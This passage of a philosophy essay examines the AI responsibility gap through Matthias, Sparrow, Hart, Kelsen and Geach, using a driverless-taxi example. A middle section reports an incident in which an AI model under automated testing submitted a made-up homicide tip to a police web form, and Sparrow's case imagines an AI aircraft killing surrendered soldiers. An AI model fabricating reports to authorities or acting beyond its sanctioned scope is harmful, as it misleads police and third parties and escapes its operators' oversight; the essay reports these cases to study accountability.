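# Responsibility as Normative Imputation and the AI Responsibility Gap

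## What is the AI responsibility gap argument?

A responsibility gap is a harm for which it seems that someone should be responsible, but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. The idea entered the philosophy of technology in 2004, when Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* applied it to machines that learn. Philosophers and lawyers have since argued mostly about gaps involving autonomous weapons and other AI systems. Similar puzzles arise with governments and corporations, where many people act together and it is hard to hold any of them responsible for the result.

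A made-up case shows the shape of the problem. A driverless taxi injures a pedestrian through a manoeuvre that no test had ever shown. The company that runs the taxi had met every safety standard. Nobody there wrote the manoeuvre into the software, which learned to drive from data, and nobody expected it. Who is responsible for the injury? The responsibility gap argument leads to the answer that nobody is:

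1. A person is responsible for a harm only if she had sufficient control over what happened, and knew, or should have known, what might happen.
2. For some harms that learning systems cause, no human being had that control and that knowledge.
3. The system itself is not the kind of thing that can bear responsibility.
4. So for some harms that learning systems cause, nobody is responsible.

Philosophers call the two requirements in premise 1 the control condition and the epistemic condition. Kiener uses these conditions to set out the worry in *AI and Responsibility*, then argues the opposite, that AI brings an abundance of responsibility.

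The conclusion in line 4 does not yet amount to a gap, since nobody is responsible for a lightning strike either, and nobody finds that puzzling. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, defines a gap as a mismatch in which leading accounts of moral responsibility allow us to attribute less responsibility than robust intuitions suggest someone should carry. The argument therefore also relies on the claim that someone ought to be responsible for this harm. That claim is intuitively appealing in the taxi case, because a company put the car on a public street to make money and the pedestrian had no say in it.

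The argument also does not apply to most accidents involving machines. Oimann (2023), in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, a survey of the debate about lethal autonomous weapons systems, separates easy cases from hard ones. In an easy case, someone uses the system as a tool, as when an engineer programs a weapon to target civilians, and that person is responsible in the ordinary way. In a hard case, the system causes harm although no human acted intentionally or carelessly. The taxi example is designed to be a hard case, but real incidents are seldom so clear-cut.

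### Matthias on learning machines

Matthias starts from how people already assign responsibility when a machine causes damage. They hold the operator responsible if the machine was working as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer if it wasn't. He explains this division by control. The manufacturer hands control to the operator through a manual that lists what the device will do, so she can predict its behavior and use it as she decides. In one of his examples, someone who burns down his house with a normally burning candle is himself to blame. If the candle explodes, the maker is to blame, because exploding isn't part of what people understand a candle to do.

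Learning upsets this arrangement because the maker can no longer hand over a fixed list of behaviour. Matthias traces the loss of control through the programming techniques of his day. A programmer who writes software line by line can inspect every statement and is responsible for any error. In an expert system, which draws conclusions from stored rules, she no longer dictates the order of steps but can still read and correct the rules. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large matrix of numbers that nobody can read directly, so its makers can only run test cases and observe the results. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, often continues while the system is in use. Errors are then part of how the system works, and its maker cannot eliminate them without stopping the learning. In genetic programming, a simulated evolution writes the program. An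 autonomous agent, a program or robot that moves about and acts without supervision, learns and acts out of its maker's sight, so the maker may not discover a fault until much later.

Matthias gives several cases, most of them mundane. In one, a learning lift leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the executive misses a meeting at considerable cost. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the lift's algorithm will eventually minimise waiting times across the building, but it could not have predicted this wait, because the lift had been changing its own settings to suit the traffic. Matthias therefore holds that the manufacturer cannot justly bear responsibility for the wait. In another case, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and runs into a small child.

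A serious objection is that the manufacturer knew some errors would happen. Matthias replies in a footnote that a statistical fact, such as that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, is no guarantee against errors and so is not a useful answer to the question of responsibility. This reply is thin, because a company that puts thousands of taxis on the road can be nearly certain that some of them will hit someone. It foresees that some injuries will happen, though not which ones. If foreseeing the general kind of harm satisfies the epistemic condition, premise 2 fails in many cases, perhaps including the taxi case. Matthias needs the stricter reading, on which the responsible person must have been able to foresee or avert the particular event. In another note, he allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without adequate warning, but he treats this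 as a different point.

His conclusion is more modest than the phrase "responsibility gap" may suggest. He accepts that society often holds nobody responsible for an accident. If a technician on Earth steers a remote-controlled vehicle into a hole on Mars, with a sandstorm in the way and radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, nobody is at fault and everyone shares the cost. But he worries that learning machines produce a growing class of harms that the traditional ways of ascribing responsibility do not fit. He thinks it is unrealistic to give up the machines and unjust to hold people responsible for what they could not control, so society must find some way to address the gap "in moral practice and legislation", though he does not specify one. He also argues very little for premise 3, since he takes the gap to concern the human side of the relationship between people and machines.

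### Sparrow on autonomous weapons

In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) argues against holding the machine itself responsible. He imagines an aircraft, directed by an advanced AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms. He stipulates that there was no targeting error and that the AI had reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human who did the same would face a charge of war crimes. Sparrow then looks for someone to hold responsible and rules out each candidate.

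The first candidates for blame are the programmers, but blaming them is fair only if they were negligent, and they may not have been. If they told the buyers that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the buyers took on that risk. More importantly, a system that learns from its experience can make choices its makers neither predicted nor encouraged. For Sparrow, this is part of what "autonomous" means. Blaming the programmers for such choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving their care.

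The commanding officer looks like a better candidate for responsibility, but Sparrow argues that blaming the officer for an autonomous weapon's choices becomes unfair at some point. An officer who orders an artillery barrage accepts that shells may land off target, and remains responsible for the decision to fire. Sparrow grants that the same reasoning would cover an autonomous weapon that was merely unpredictable. But the military wants these weapons because they choose their own targets, and he thinks that this is more than a wide margin of error. The officer's orders influence the choice without determining it. Sparrow admits that the sense in which the weapon "could" choose otherwise remains somewhat mysterious, and a reader who finds it too mysterious may well conclude that the officer is still responsible, as with artillery.

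Sparrow argues that to hold someone morally responsible is to regard them as a proper target of blame and punishment, and that punishment must make its target suffer. Damaging a robot or cutting off its access to the web would satisfy a wish for revenge, but to be punished, the robot would have to suffer in a way that would make us feel we had seriously wronged it if it later turned out to be innocent. A robot that could suffer in this way would be a person in the moral sense, so sending it to war would still put a person at risk. Sparrow doubts that any machine will ever meet this standard. He compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but do not understand enough to be responsible themselves.

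From this, Sparrow concludes that deploying such weapons would be unethical. His conclusion also depends on a premise from the ethics of war, that fighting justly requires someone who can be held responsible for the deaths. A weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible violates this requirement, though individual accidents do not. Matthias and Sparrow draw opposite practical lessons from much the same reasoning, since Matthias wants moral practice and the law to adapt to the machines, while Sparrow wants armies to do without them. Sparrow's conclusion does not extend to the taxi without further argument, because few people think that road traffic is permissible only if someone is to blame for every road death.

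### What "responsible" can mean

Both versions use the word "responsible" in several senses at once. In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated four of them with a story about a sea captain who drank every night of a voyage and lost his ship. As captain, he was responsible for everyone aboard. This is role responsibility, the duties that come with a position. The captain said a storm was responsible for the loss, which is causal responsibility. Doctors considered him responsible for his actions, meaning that he could understand, reason and control his conduct. Hart called this capacity responsibility. The courts found him responsible, so he was subject to punishment and had to pay for the losses. Hart called this liability responsibility, and he gave it a moral counterpart, which is deserving blame or owing amends.

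For arguments about AI, we need to divide the last sense further. Liability is being subject to a consequence, such as paying damages, whether or not one deserves blame. Blameworthiness is deserving blame for what one did. Answerability, which Hart does not list separately, is being the person from whom others may demand an explanation or justification of a harm. Matthias opens with answerability. He writes that when we judge someone responsible, we mean either that she should be able to explain her intentions and beliefs when asked, or that she is rightly subject to reactions such as resentment and praise. He then applies the same control condition to both, although they are different things.

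In the taxi case, the responsibility gap is that nobody deserves blame for the injury. There is no causal gap, because the car's manoeuvre injured the pedestrian. There is no gap in role responsibility either, because running a safe service was the company's job before the accident and still is. The company's engineers and managers have the capacities of ordinary adults, but the taxi, as far as anyone has reason to believe, does not. The pedestrian can demand an explanation from the company, and "our tests never showed this" is one, even if it is disappointing. Whether the company must pay depends on the law where the accident happened.

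The argument is strongest when "responsible" means "blameworthy" throughout. Most people accept that nobody deserves blame for what she could neither control nor foresee, so premise 1 then looks almost obviously true. If "responsible" means "liable", the premise is false of many existing legal systems, which make people pay for some harms regardless of fault. If it means "answerable", the premise is doubtful at best, because an organisation can owe an account of an event it did not expect. Intuitions about blame therefore support premise 1 only in the first sense, and they don't show that there is nobody to pay or to explain.

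Matthias says he will treat moral and legal responsibility together, including liability, and in his summary he concludes from the machine's unpredictability that the manufacturer can be neither morally responsible nor liable. Sparrow is more careful to set causal responsibility aside, but he also combines moral and legal responsibility. He asks for answerability when he says that grieving relatives are entitled to know who is responsible for a death and for what reasons, and for someone to punish when he worries that war crimes would go unprosecuted. Oimann finds the same mixture in many later discussions.

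A defender can accept all of this and restate the argument for blameworthiness alone. The gap is then narrower, but it remains, and it may be the one that matters most to the victim. Compensation does not satisfy the wish to punish someone, and when nobody is a fitting target for punishment, the result is what John Danaher calls the retribution gap.

In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) compares existing definitions of a responsibility gap, judges the current concept defective, and proposes two replacements. The first, an epistemic responsibility gap, is a difficulty in identifying who is to blame. The second, a control misalignment, concerns how control is distributed, regardless of who is to blame. In the earlier paper *Artificial agents*, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024) describe a closely related "control gap", which arises when an agent's causal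 control over events does not match the moral control that it ought to have, or at least to imitate.

One problem can arise without the other. Suppose that one of the taxi company's engineers had been careless, but her work was so mixed up with that of forty colleagues that no investigator could trace the carelessness to her. Someone would then be to blame but nobody could say who, which is an epistemic gap. In the original case nobody was careless, so there is nobody to identify, and it is not obvious that the epistemic concept applies. We can still ask whether a company should run a car whose behaviour in traffic it cannot anticipate better than this, which is the question about control. That question is about what the company ought to change in future, and we can answer it without deciding whether anyone deserves blame for the injury.

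### A false tip in Philadelphia

A real incident is messier than the taxi example. On July 18, 2026, the AI company Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to the Philadelphia police and asked the public for information about an unsolved homicide, and the model filled in the form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model claimed to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the site contained no description of a perpetrator. Anthropic had instructed the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

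The tip did little damage. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police found it in their records marked as spam and that nobody had forwarded it for investigation. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found it in its own test logs only on September 28, 72 days after the event. Anthropic told the police on October 7 and published its account two days later. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the submission of sensitive forms on real websites as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour and describes the real-world impact of the known cases as minimal.

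This may be a responsibility gap. No person composed the tip or knew of it when the model sent it, and the model is no better a candidate for blame than Sparrow's aircraft. So far the case resembles the taxi. But a critic can say that anyone who runs a model on random live websites should expect it to fill in a form eventually, and that the missing instruction was an oversight. If so, somebody should have known what might happen, and the case is not a hard one.

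The police could criticize Anthropic without settling this. In a statement quoted by Fortune, they said that technology companies must take all appropriate steps to keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement, and they called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", as Bot Mutiny reported. The second criticism is about human conduct, because people at Anthropic could have read the logs sooner, whatever they could have foreseen about the form. Matthias expected the makers of autonomous agents to learn of faults late and counted this as another way of losing control, but the Philadelphia police treated the delay as a failing of the company in its own right. Police officials also met Anthropic's representatives, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026), so somebody could answer for the tip even if nobody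 deserved blame for sending it.

### Where the imputation reply attacks

Most critics of the argument have challenged premise 2, the claim that no human had enough control and knowledge. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that responsibility gaps exist. They argue that some of the harms are blameless, so nothing is missing when nobody takes the blame. For the other harms, they argue, designers, engineers, software developers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame. Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, responds to the worry about weapons by pointing to the military chain of command, which already distributes responsibility among decision makers at different levels and limits what each may do. On his view, responsibility for an autonomous weapon's actions can go to its creators and to its civilian and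 military superiors.

Some also dispute premise 3, that the machine cannot bear responsibility. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* addresses Sparrow's worry that there would be nobody to punish, and its title suggests that it defends punishing the robots themselves.

These replies accept premise 1, that responsibility requires control and foresight or something close to them, and look harder for someone who meets those conditions. The imputation reply rejects premise 1. To impute an act, a harm or a consequence to someone is to assign it to them under a norm, rather than to discover a causal link. If responsibility is assigned in this way, control and foresight are conditions that many rules include, often for good reasons, but a community may adopt a rule without them. Someone who takes this view can accept everything in the taxi story, including that nobody at the company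 could have foreseen the manoeuvre and that the car is not a moral agent, and still hold that the company is responsible because a rule assigns the injury to it.

Some proposals are hard to place on either side. *Closing the Responsibility Gap* recommends allocating responsibility where nobody seems to have it, which sounds like imputation. But it makes the allocation depend on people's control as well as on the personal benefits they expected.

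Rejecting premise 1 is hardly controversial if "responsible" means liable, since the law already makes some people pay without proof of fault. The rejection is a much stronger claim if the word means blameworthy. Even if a rule makes the taxi company the bearer of the injury, it is far from clear that anyone there would deserve blame as a result.

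## What does it mean to impute responsibility by a rule?

The idea that a rule can make someone responsible is much older than learning machines. The Austrian legal theorist Hans Kelsen (1881–1973) developed it most thoroughly. Kelsen wanted to describe law without mixing in morals, politics or the psychology of the people who obey it. He set out this "pure theory of law" in a short book, *Reine Rechtslehre* (1934), which he rewrote almost entirely for its second edition in 1960. In both editions, he argues that lawyers connect one event with another by imputation, as scientists do by cause and effect.

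### "Is" and "ought to be"

A law of nature and a legal rule each join a condition to a consequence. If someone heats a metal ball, it expands. If someone steals, a court ought to send him to prison. Artosi (2025), in *Can (Should) Law Do Without Free Will?*, quotes Kelsen's formula for the difference, which amounts to this:

- A law of nature has the form "if A is, B is".
- A legal rule has the form "if A is, B ought to be", even if B never happens.

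Kelsen calls the second connection imputation. In *Teoría pura del derecho* (1982), the Spanish translation of the second edition, he traces it to an act of will, such as a legislature's vote, whereas heat expands metal whatever anybody decides. He uses "ought" more broadly than people do in everyday speech, to cover consequences that the law commands, authorises or merely permits. The condition need not be a wrong. In one of his examples, the authorities ought to confine a person to an institution if she has a contagious disease. A rule can therefore start from an event that nobody chose, as the taxi case requires.

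If a metal ball failed to expand, physicists would have to revise the law, but the law of theft doesn't need revising when a thief escapes. In *General Theory of Law and State* (1945), Kelsen points out that the rule remains valid for the judge who cannot get hold of the thief. For the same reason, "A is legally obliged to pay B 1,000" doesn't mean that A will probably pay. If a rule makes the taxi company responsible and the company goes bankrupt the next day, the pedestrian may get nothing, but the company owed her the money.

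Kelsen argues that a norm's validity always rests on another norm, and that the series stops at a "basic norm" that people presuppose without deriving it from anything. He concedes that no compelling argument can refute an anarchist who sees only naked force where lawyers see law. People can interpret events through norms, but they don't have to. A lawyer can also do so without approving of the rule. She can report that a consequence attaches to an act under German law while thinking the rule unjust. So the statement that the taxi company is responsible under a certain rule may be true without settling whether the rule is fair.

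### The taxi accident, told twice

In a causal report of the accident, the car's sensors picked up a pedestrian stepping out beside a parked van, and what the software had learned from recorded drives turned that input into a swerve, which broke her leg. Each of these events has earlier causes, including the choice of recordings, the delivery that put the van there and the phone call that made her late, and those have causes too. The effects also continue, through her hospital treatment and lost wages. An investigator will stop only because they have learned enough for their purpose. In a passage that Artosi quotes, Kelsen describes the causal chain as "endless in both directions", so no event in it is the natural place for responsibility to stop.

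The same accident can also be treated as a case of imputation. Suppose the city has adopted a rule that if a driverless taxi in service injures someone, the company that runs the taxi ought to compensate that person. An official applying the rule has to find out only whether the taxi was in service, whether it injured the woman, and which company ran it. The rule still relies on a causal fact, that the taxi injured the woman, but the rest of the causal chain is irrelevant. The official doesn't ask whether anyone could have foreseen the swerve, because foresight is not one of the rule's conditions.

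Kelsen's series has only two members, the condition and the consequence, and it ends with a person or, more exactly in his view, with a person's behaviour. He allows an event that isn't human behaviour, such as the swerve, into a rule when it has an essential connection with something people do or fail to do. Here, people run a taxi service, and the imputation ends there, although the causal chain continues through the company and beyond it.

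### Conditions, consequences and companies

So far, "imputation" has meant the link between a condition and its consequence. Kelsen also used the word for something else. Relac (2021), in *Kelsen's Doctrine of Imputation*, sets out the two uses:

- **Peripheral imputation** connects a condition with a consequence under a norm, as the taxi rule connects the injury with compensation.
- **Central imputation** connects an act with a legal subject, such as a company or a state, when a human being acted on its behalf. When a manager signs a contract, the law treats the signature as the company's.

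In 1934, Kelsen described central and peripheral imputation as entirely different operations. Peripheral imputation was the later idea, but Kelsen came to regard it as the more fundamental, according to the Kelsen scholar Stanley Paulson, whom Relac cites.

In the second edition, Kelsen denies that a third link, between an act and the human being who performed it, is imputation at all. Conduct is inseparable from the person whose conduct it is, so no legal norm is needed to connect them. When lawyers say that a small child or a mentally ill person is not "imputable", they mean that no rule attaches a punishment to the deed, not that someone else did it.

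This is plausible for children but much less helpful for taxis. Nobody at the company swerved, so the conduct does not already belong to anyone there, and only a rule can connect it with the company. The rule could use central imputation, which would treat the swerve as the company's own act, as though the car were an employee. That extends Kelsen's concept beyond the human acts it covers. The rule could instead use peripheral imputation, so that the swerve triggers a payment but remains nobody's act.

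The pedestrian gets the same money whether we say "the company ran you down" or "the company must pay because its car injured you", but only the first sounds like an accusation. (The difference shrinks if H. L. A. Hart was right that sentences such as "he did it" primarily assign responsibility.) A defender of the imputation reply should prefer the second, peripheral version, since it doesn't require anyone to pretend the company did something it didn't. But that version establishes only what Hart calls liability responsibility, and doesn't imply that the company deserves blame.

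### Who has the duty and who is liable

Kelsen distinguishes the person who has a legal duty from the person who is liable. On his account, a person has a legal duty to behave in a certain way if the law attaches a sanction to the opposite behaviour. The duty therefore falls on the person whose conduct can trigger the sanction, and liability falls on the person who receives it. These are usually the same person, but a rule has to specify both and can specify different people.

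Kelsen gives examples from older legal orders and relations between states. A murderer's family answers for the murder, a prince for offences by his subjects, and a people for violations of law by the organs of its state. He also includes wrongs that the law imputes to a corporation. Only the murderer broke the duty not to kill. His relatives are liable regardless of what they intended or foresaw, so their liability is both vicarious and without fault. A legal order doesn't have to consider the offender's state of mind either. In a passage that Artosi quotes, Kelsen writes that it may prescribe sanctions for behaviour "brought about by whatever motives".

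Few readers would want to follow the precedent of punishing a murderer's cousins. Kelsen is describing what a legal order can do, and he would readily agree that this doesn't settle what one should do. He does say that when someone other than the wrongdoer is sanctioned, the lawmaker always assumes some connection between the two, but this is a very weak limit because the connection may be fictitious. The taxi company has a real connection with the injury, because it put the car on the road and collects the fares, and those facts do more to justify the rule than anything in Kelsen's theory.

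The cousins are also a problem for Kelsen's own definitions. In 1934 he defined a wrong as conduct that the rule makes a condition of the sanction, by the person the sanction is directed against. When the sanction falls on the family, the wrong is someone else's conduct, so he has to add that the wrongdoer and the target are always physically or legally identical, which looks like an ad hoc fix. Duarte D'almeida (2022), in *Wrongs and Sanctions in the Pure Theory of Law*, agrees with Kelsen's critics that he never found a suitable definition of a legal wrong, but thinks they misdiagnosed the reason. The problem matters little for the taxi rule, which can apply without a wrong.

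For Kelsen, a sanction is an act of coercion, and a request for payment is not yet coercion. One of his standard examples is that if someone does not pay his debts, officials ought to seize his property. In this form, the taxi rule is that if a taxi injures someone and the company does not compensate her, officials ought to seize the company's assets. The company had no control over the swerve, but it knows that it owes the money and has ordinary control over whether it pays. Someone who insists on the control condition can therefore accept the seizure for nonpayment and dispute only whether the company should have owed anything in the first place.

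### Kant's free author

Kelsen took the word "imputation" from a tradition that gave it a very different meaning. In a passage of *The Metaphysics of Morals* that Relac quotes, Immanuel Kant defines imputing in the moral sense as judging that someone is the author, or "free cause", of an event. The event then counts as a deed and falls under laws.

On Kant's definition, a judgement of imputation is mistaken if the supposed author was not a free cause, and no legislature can correct it by passing a rule. The definition therefore already includes something close to the control condition, and applying it to the taxi gives much the same result as the responsibility gap argument. No human being freely authored the swerve, and the car is not a free cause, so there is nobody to impute it to.

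Calling responsibility "a matter of imputation" doesn't settle whether it requires freedom, because Kant and Kelsen use the term differently. Imputation in Kant's sense requires freedom, while in Kelsen's sense it does so only if the rule makes freedom a condition. The imputation reply to the gap argument depends on Kelsen's sense, so it would be a mistake to cite Kant in support of it.

### Free because responsible

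Kelsen goes further and turns the relation between freedom and responsibility around. People usually suppose that we may hold a person responsible because she is free. In the essay *Causality and Imputation* (1950) and again in the second edition, Kelsen argues for the opposite order:

1. Human behaviour has causes, like everything else in nature, and those causes have causes.
2. In the causal order, then, no human act is ever a starting point.
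3. Under a norm, however, the series does stop, because the punishment or reward attaches to a person's behaviour and goes no further back.
4. To call a person free, as a moral or legal subject, is to say that imputation ends with her behaviour.
5. So she is free because others impute consequences to what she does.

This explains how courts can decide cases while philosophers argue about free will, but it is harder to accept as a theory of freedom. If being free just means being the end point of an imputation, a legislature can make people free or unfree by amending a statute. A seven-year-old would become free on the day parliament lowered the age of criminal responsibility to seven, though most people would say that parliament had started punishing children who were no freer than before.

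Artosi identifies two supporting arguments. The first is that if imputation is a different connection from causation, it doesn't require the fiction of an uncaused will. That seems right for law. The second is that even determinists, who think that causes settle everything we do, don't conclude that crimes should go unpunished. But this only describes what determinists think, and leaves open whether they are entitled to think it.

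Artosi prefers an argument from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who holds that punishment reconnects a wrongdoer with the correct values he flouted. He flouted them regardless of what caused him to, so the reason for punishing him remains, although causal determination may lessen the degree of flouting. This is a serious defence of punishment without free will, but it doesn't apply to the taxi company, which met every safety standard and didn't flout any values.

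The debate about free will is separate from the debate about the responsibility gap, though the two are easy to confuse. Kelsen denies that responsibility requires an exemption from causality, and Matthias never said that it did. Matthias meant the ordinary control that makers lose when a system goes on learning in use, and they lose it whether or not determinism is true. One can agree with Kelsen about free will and still think it unjust to hold people responsible for what they could not, in the everyday sense, control. Kelsen's separation of duty from liability is the part of his theory that is relevant to the gap, and it doesn't depend on his view of freedom.

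### Norms as causes

In section 23 of the second edition, Kelsen makes a claim that seems to undercut the contrast he began with. He writes that the function of a legal order is to induce people to behave as it commands. It succeeds only if the idea of the norm becomes a motive, and so a cause, of what they do. He concludes that imputation is possible only where causes can determine the will.

Artosi argues that this conflicts with the rest of the theory. Elsewhere in the book, Kelsen holds that a norm makes sense only if people can act against it, since there is no point in commanding what must happen anyway. He also warns that anyone who sees legal acts merely as causes of behaviour misses the "ought". In 1934 he had compared that view to a picture of a hunter who lays bait for game. Artosi asks what distinguishes imputation from causation if norms are causes and behaviour is their effect.

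Kelsen saw part of the difficulty and answered with an example. No law of nature makes people always tell the truth. Causes, such as the advantage they expect, determine when they tell the truth and when they lie. A norm against lying can be one more cause. A norm against dying would be senseless, because the idea of it could not affect whether people die.

This answer is better than Artosi allows. A rule's meaning is separate from what people do when they hear of it. A price tag influences shoppers, but "this costs five euros" is not a prediction of what they will do. The idea was also not entirely new in 1960. In *Reine Rechtslehre*, Kelsen had already written that law works by threatening people with an evil they want to avoid, and in *General Theory of Law and State* he treated supplying such motives as the function of every social order. He also wrote in the latter book that a norm is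 valid only if it belongs to an effective order, meaning one that people by and large follow, but that their following it is not the reason the norm is valid.

Artosi is more convincing when he borrows Nozick's distinction between an act that has a cause and an act that its causes made inevitable. For norms to work, they must be able to influence people's choices, but they need not determine those choices. Section 23 therefore supports the modest claim that imputation is useless where nobody can respond to norms, but not Kelsen's stronger claim that imputation presupposes an unfree will.

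Even the modest claim constrains the imputation reply. Kelsen wrote in 1934 that only a being with reason and will can be moved by the idea of a norm, and he attributed early legal sanctions against animals and objects to the belief that these had souls. A rule that makes the taxi company pay can affect how many cars it runs next year and how it tests them, but "punishing" the car would have no effect unless the car could understand the threat. So the bearer of responsibility must still have some control over its future conduct, though not necessarily over the swerve that injured the pedestrian.

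### Fault as a condition of the rule

The taxi rule above closed the gap because it listed very little. Here it is again, beside a variant:

- **Rule 1.** If a driverless taxi in service injures someone, the company that runs it ought to compensate her.
- **Rule 2.** If a driverless taxi in service injures someone, and the company failed to take reasonable care, the company ought to compensate her.

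Both rules are imputations in Kelsen's sense. Each attaches a consequence to a condition, somebody has to enact it, and it remains valid even if nobody pays. Under Rule 1, the company is responsible for the injury. Under Rule 2, it isn't, because nobody there was careless. If the city has no other rule for such cases, nobody is responsible for the pedestrian's broken leg, and the responsibility gap reappears under Rule 2.

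Kelsen's theory allows rules like the second. His remarks about children and the mentally ill show how a legal order can make a person's capacities a condition of punishment and can add intention, knowledge or carelessness in the same way. Existing law contains rules of both types. A community could even write the control condition and the epistemic condition into its rule word for word. Premise 1 of the gap argument would then be true in that community, as a description of its norms.

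The false tip in Philadelphia shows how a rule's wording can determine who is responsible. A rule might say that anyone who knowingly sends the police false information about a crime ought to pay a fine. No person at Anthropic knew of the tip when the model submitted it, so this rule would impute it to nobody. If the rule instead said "anyone who sends, or whose software sends", the company would be liable, and the dispute over whether someone should have expected the model to fill in a form would not affect the fine.

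Someone who thinks that responsibility requires control can therefore accept everything Kelsen says about the form of norms and still defend Rule 2, arguing that it is unjust to burden a company for what it could not have prevented. To answer her, a defender of Rule 1 needs reasons for leaving fault out, and a pure theory of law excludes such reasons by design.

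## Does calling someone responsible report a fact or confer a status?

H. L. A. Hart once defended an idea about ordinary speech that resembles Kelsen's theory of norms. In "The Ascription of Responsibility and Rights" (1949), he argued that people who say "he did it" are holding someone responsible for an event more than describing it, just as "I did it" is often a confession and "you did it" an accusation. If Hart was right, the responsibility gap argument may seem to go wrong from the start, because it treats responsibility as a fact that investigators look for after an accident and fail to find.

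### Hart on "he did it"

Hart modelled his account on the language of property. A father who hands his son a gold watch and says "this is yours" is giving the watch away, not reporting who owns it. Hart thought that past-tense verbs of action often work similarly. He also allowed for descriptive uses, as when a landowner points out a field to visitors and says "this is mine".

Duarte d'Almeida (2016), in *Geach and Ascriptivism*, reconstructs Hart's argument. We see a blow land and say "Smith hit her". Then we learn that Smith was hammering in a nail and she got in the way, that she was about to attack him, that a bully forced him to do it, or that he is mad. In each case, Hart thinks, we would withdraw or at least qualify "he hit her", although we are as certain as before that the blow landed. The sentence must therefore have done more than describe the blow. Hart writes that we have to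 "judge again: not describe again", in a passage quoted in Faroldi's *The Normative Structure of Responsibility* (2014).

Hart called such judgements defeasible. He took the word from property law, where a defeasible interest lasts unless a certain event ends it. His main example was contract. A law student may know that a valid contract needs two parties, an offer, an acceptance and something given in return, but she doesn't understand contracts until she also learns what can defeat one. In the same way, "he did it" stands unless someone shows an excuse. Hart concluded that no list of necessary and sufficient conditions could define contract or action.

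The accident is a better example than self-defence. If Smith acted in self-defence, he still hit her, and most people would go on saying so. Even with the accident, a critic can reply that "hit" already suggested that Smith meant to do it, so the first description was false. Hart rejected this reply because he did not think that the various excuses all show that the same mental event was missing.

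Defeasibility fits the taxi case well whether or not Hart was right about "hit". "The company is responsible" might hold unless the company has an excuse, and "nobody could have foreseen the swerve" might be one. The gap argument assumes that this excuse always works. Defenders of a rule of payment without fault think a community can decide not to accept the excuse.

### Geach's conditional

The philosopher Peter Geach invented the name "ascriptivism" for views like Hart's in order to attack them. The main objection in Geach (1960), in *Ascriptivism*, is about what happens to a sentence when it becomes part of a longer one. Take this argument:

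1. If he did it, he should pay.
2. He did it.
3. So he should pay.

Someone who asserts line 1 accuses nobody, and may even be convinced that he is innocent. She therefore isn't using "he did it" to ascribe anything in line 1, though she may well be in line 2. If the meaning of those words consisted in the act of ascribing, they would mean different things in the two lines, and the argument would equivocate, like an inference from "banks lend money" to "river banks lend money." But the argument is obviously valid, so "he did it" must have the same content whether or not anyone is accusing him.

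Geach's own example was "if gambling is bad, inviting people to gamble is bad", which condemns neither. He took the distinction between predicating something and asserting it from the logician Gottlob Frege. The objection also applies to the word "responsible". City councillors debating the taxi rule must be able to say "if the company is responsible for every injury, it will run fewer cars" before they have made anyone responsible.

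Geach also complained that Hart had chosen his examples badly. Most of what people do is neither wrong nor suspicious, and it would be "absurdly solemn" to speak of imputation when someone has merely opened a window.

Geach adds a story about a community that punished even accidental killing with death. A man fell out of a coconut palm and broke a bystander's neck, and the bystander's brother demanded the man's life. The chief told the man to stand under the tree and invited the brother to climb up and fall on him, but the brother declined. Geach concludes that the brother knew the difference between falling on someone deliberately and by accident, although his moral code did not distinguish between them.

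Geach meant this case as evidence against ascriptivism, but it is also useful to a defender of the imputation reply. The community imputed the death to a man who had no control over his fall, and it did not need to pretend that he had jumped. Showing that such imputation is possible may not be enough, though, since most readers will be relieved that the man got away.

Geach's own view was that to ascribe an act to someone is to describe how it was caused. He pointed to ancient Greek, in which *aitia* means "cause" and *aitios* means "responsible". Kelsen drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same word. He thought that the idea of causation had grown out of the idea of imputation, as Faroldi explains in *Responsibility Regardless of Causation* (2014). The history of a word probably can't settle the question.

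### What Hart gave up

Hart accepted the criticism. He left the 1949 paper out of his 1968 collection of essays on punishment and cited Geach's article as one of two that had persuaded him. In an interview twenty years later, he said that the paper contained some useful and true things but that its central claim was wrong.

Duarte d'Almeida argues that Hart conceded too much. Hart had claimed that people characteristically say "he did it" to hold someone responsible, and that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions captures what "he did it" means. Geach showed that the second claim doesn't follow from the first. But Hart based the second claim on defeasibility, an idea he took from contract law, and his discussion of contract doesn't depend on any special use of language. Duarte d'Almeida leaves open whether there were other good reasons to withdraw the paper.

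This seems right about the structure of Hart's argument, but it doesn't solve Geach's problem. Anyone who defends the claim about definition still has to explain what "he did it" means after "if". Whether it is asserted on its own or follows "if", it could mean that the facts call for holding him responsible and that no excuse defeats this. That reading works in a conditional, but it makes "he did it" something that can be true or false, which leaves little of the idea that it isn't a description.

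Defeasibility has been better received than ascriptivism. Loui (1995), in *Hart's Critics on Defeasible Concepts and Ascriptivism*, calls it the part of Hart's paper that readers have found most agreeable, and thinks that even the link between acts and responsibility is less mistaken than some critics supposed.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Suppose that Hart had been right about everything in 1949. The imputation reply still wouldn't follow, because "responsibility is ascribed" can mean at least three different things:

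- **Language.** Sentences such as "he did it" primarily assign responsibility and do not primarily describe an event. This is ascriptivism.
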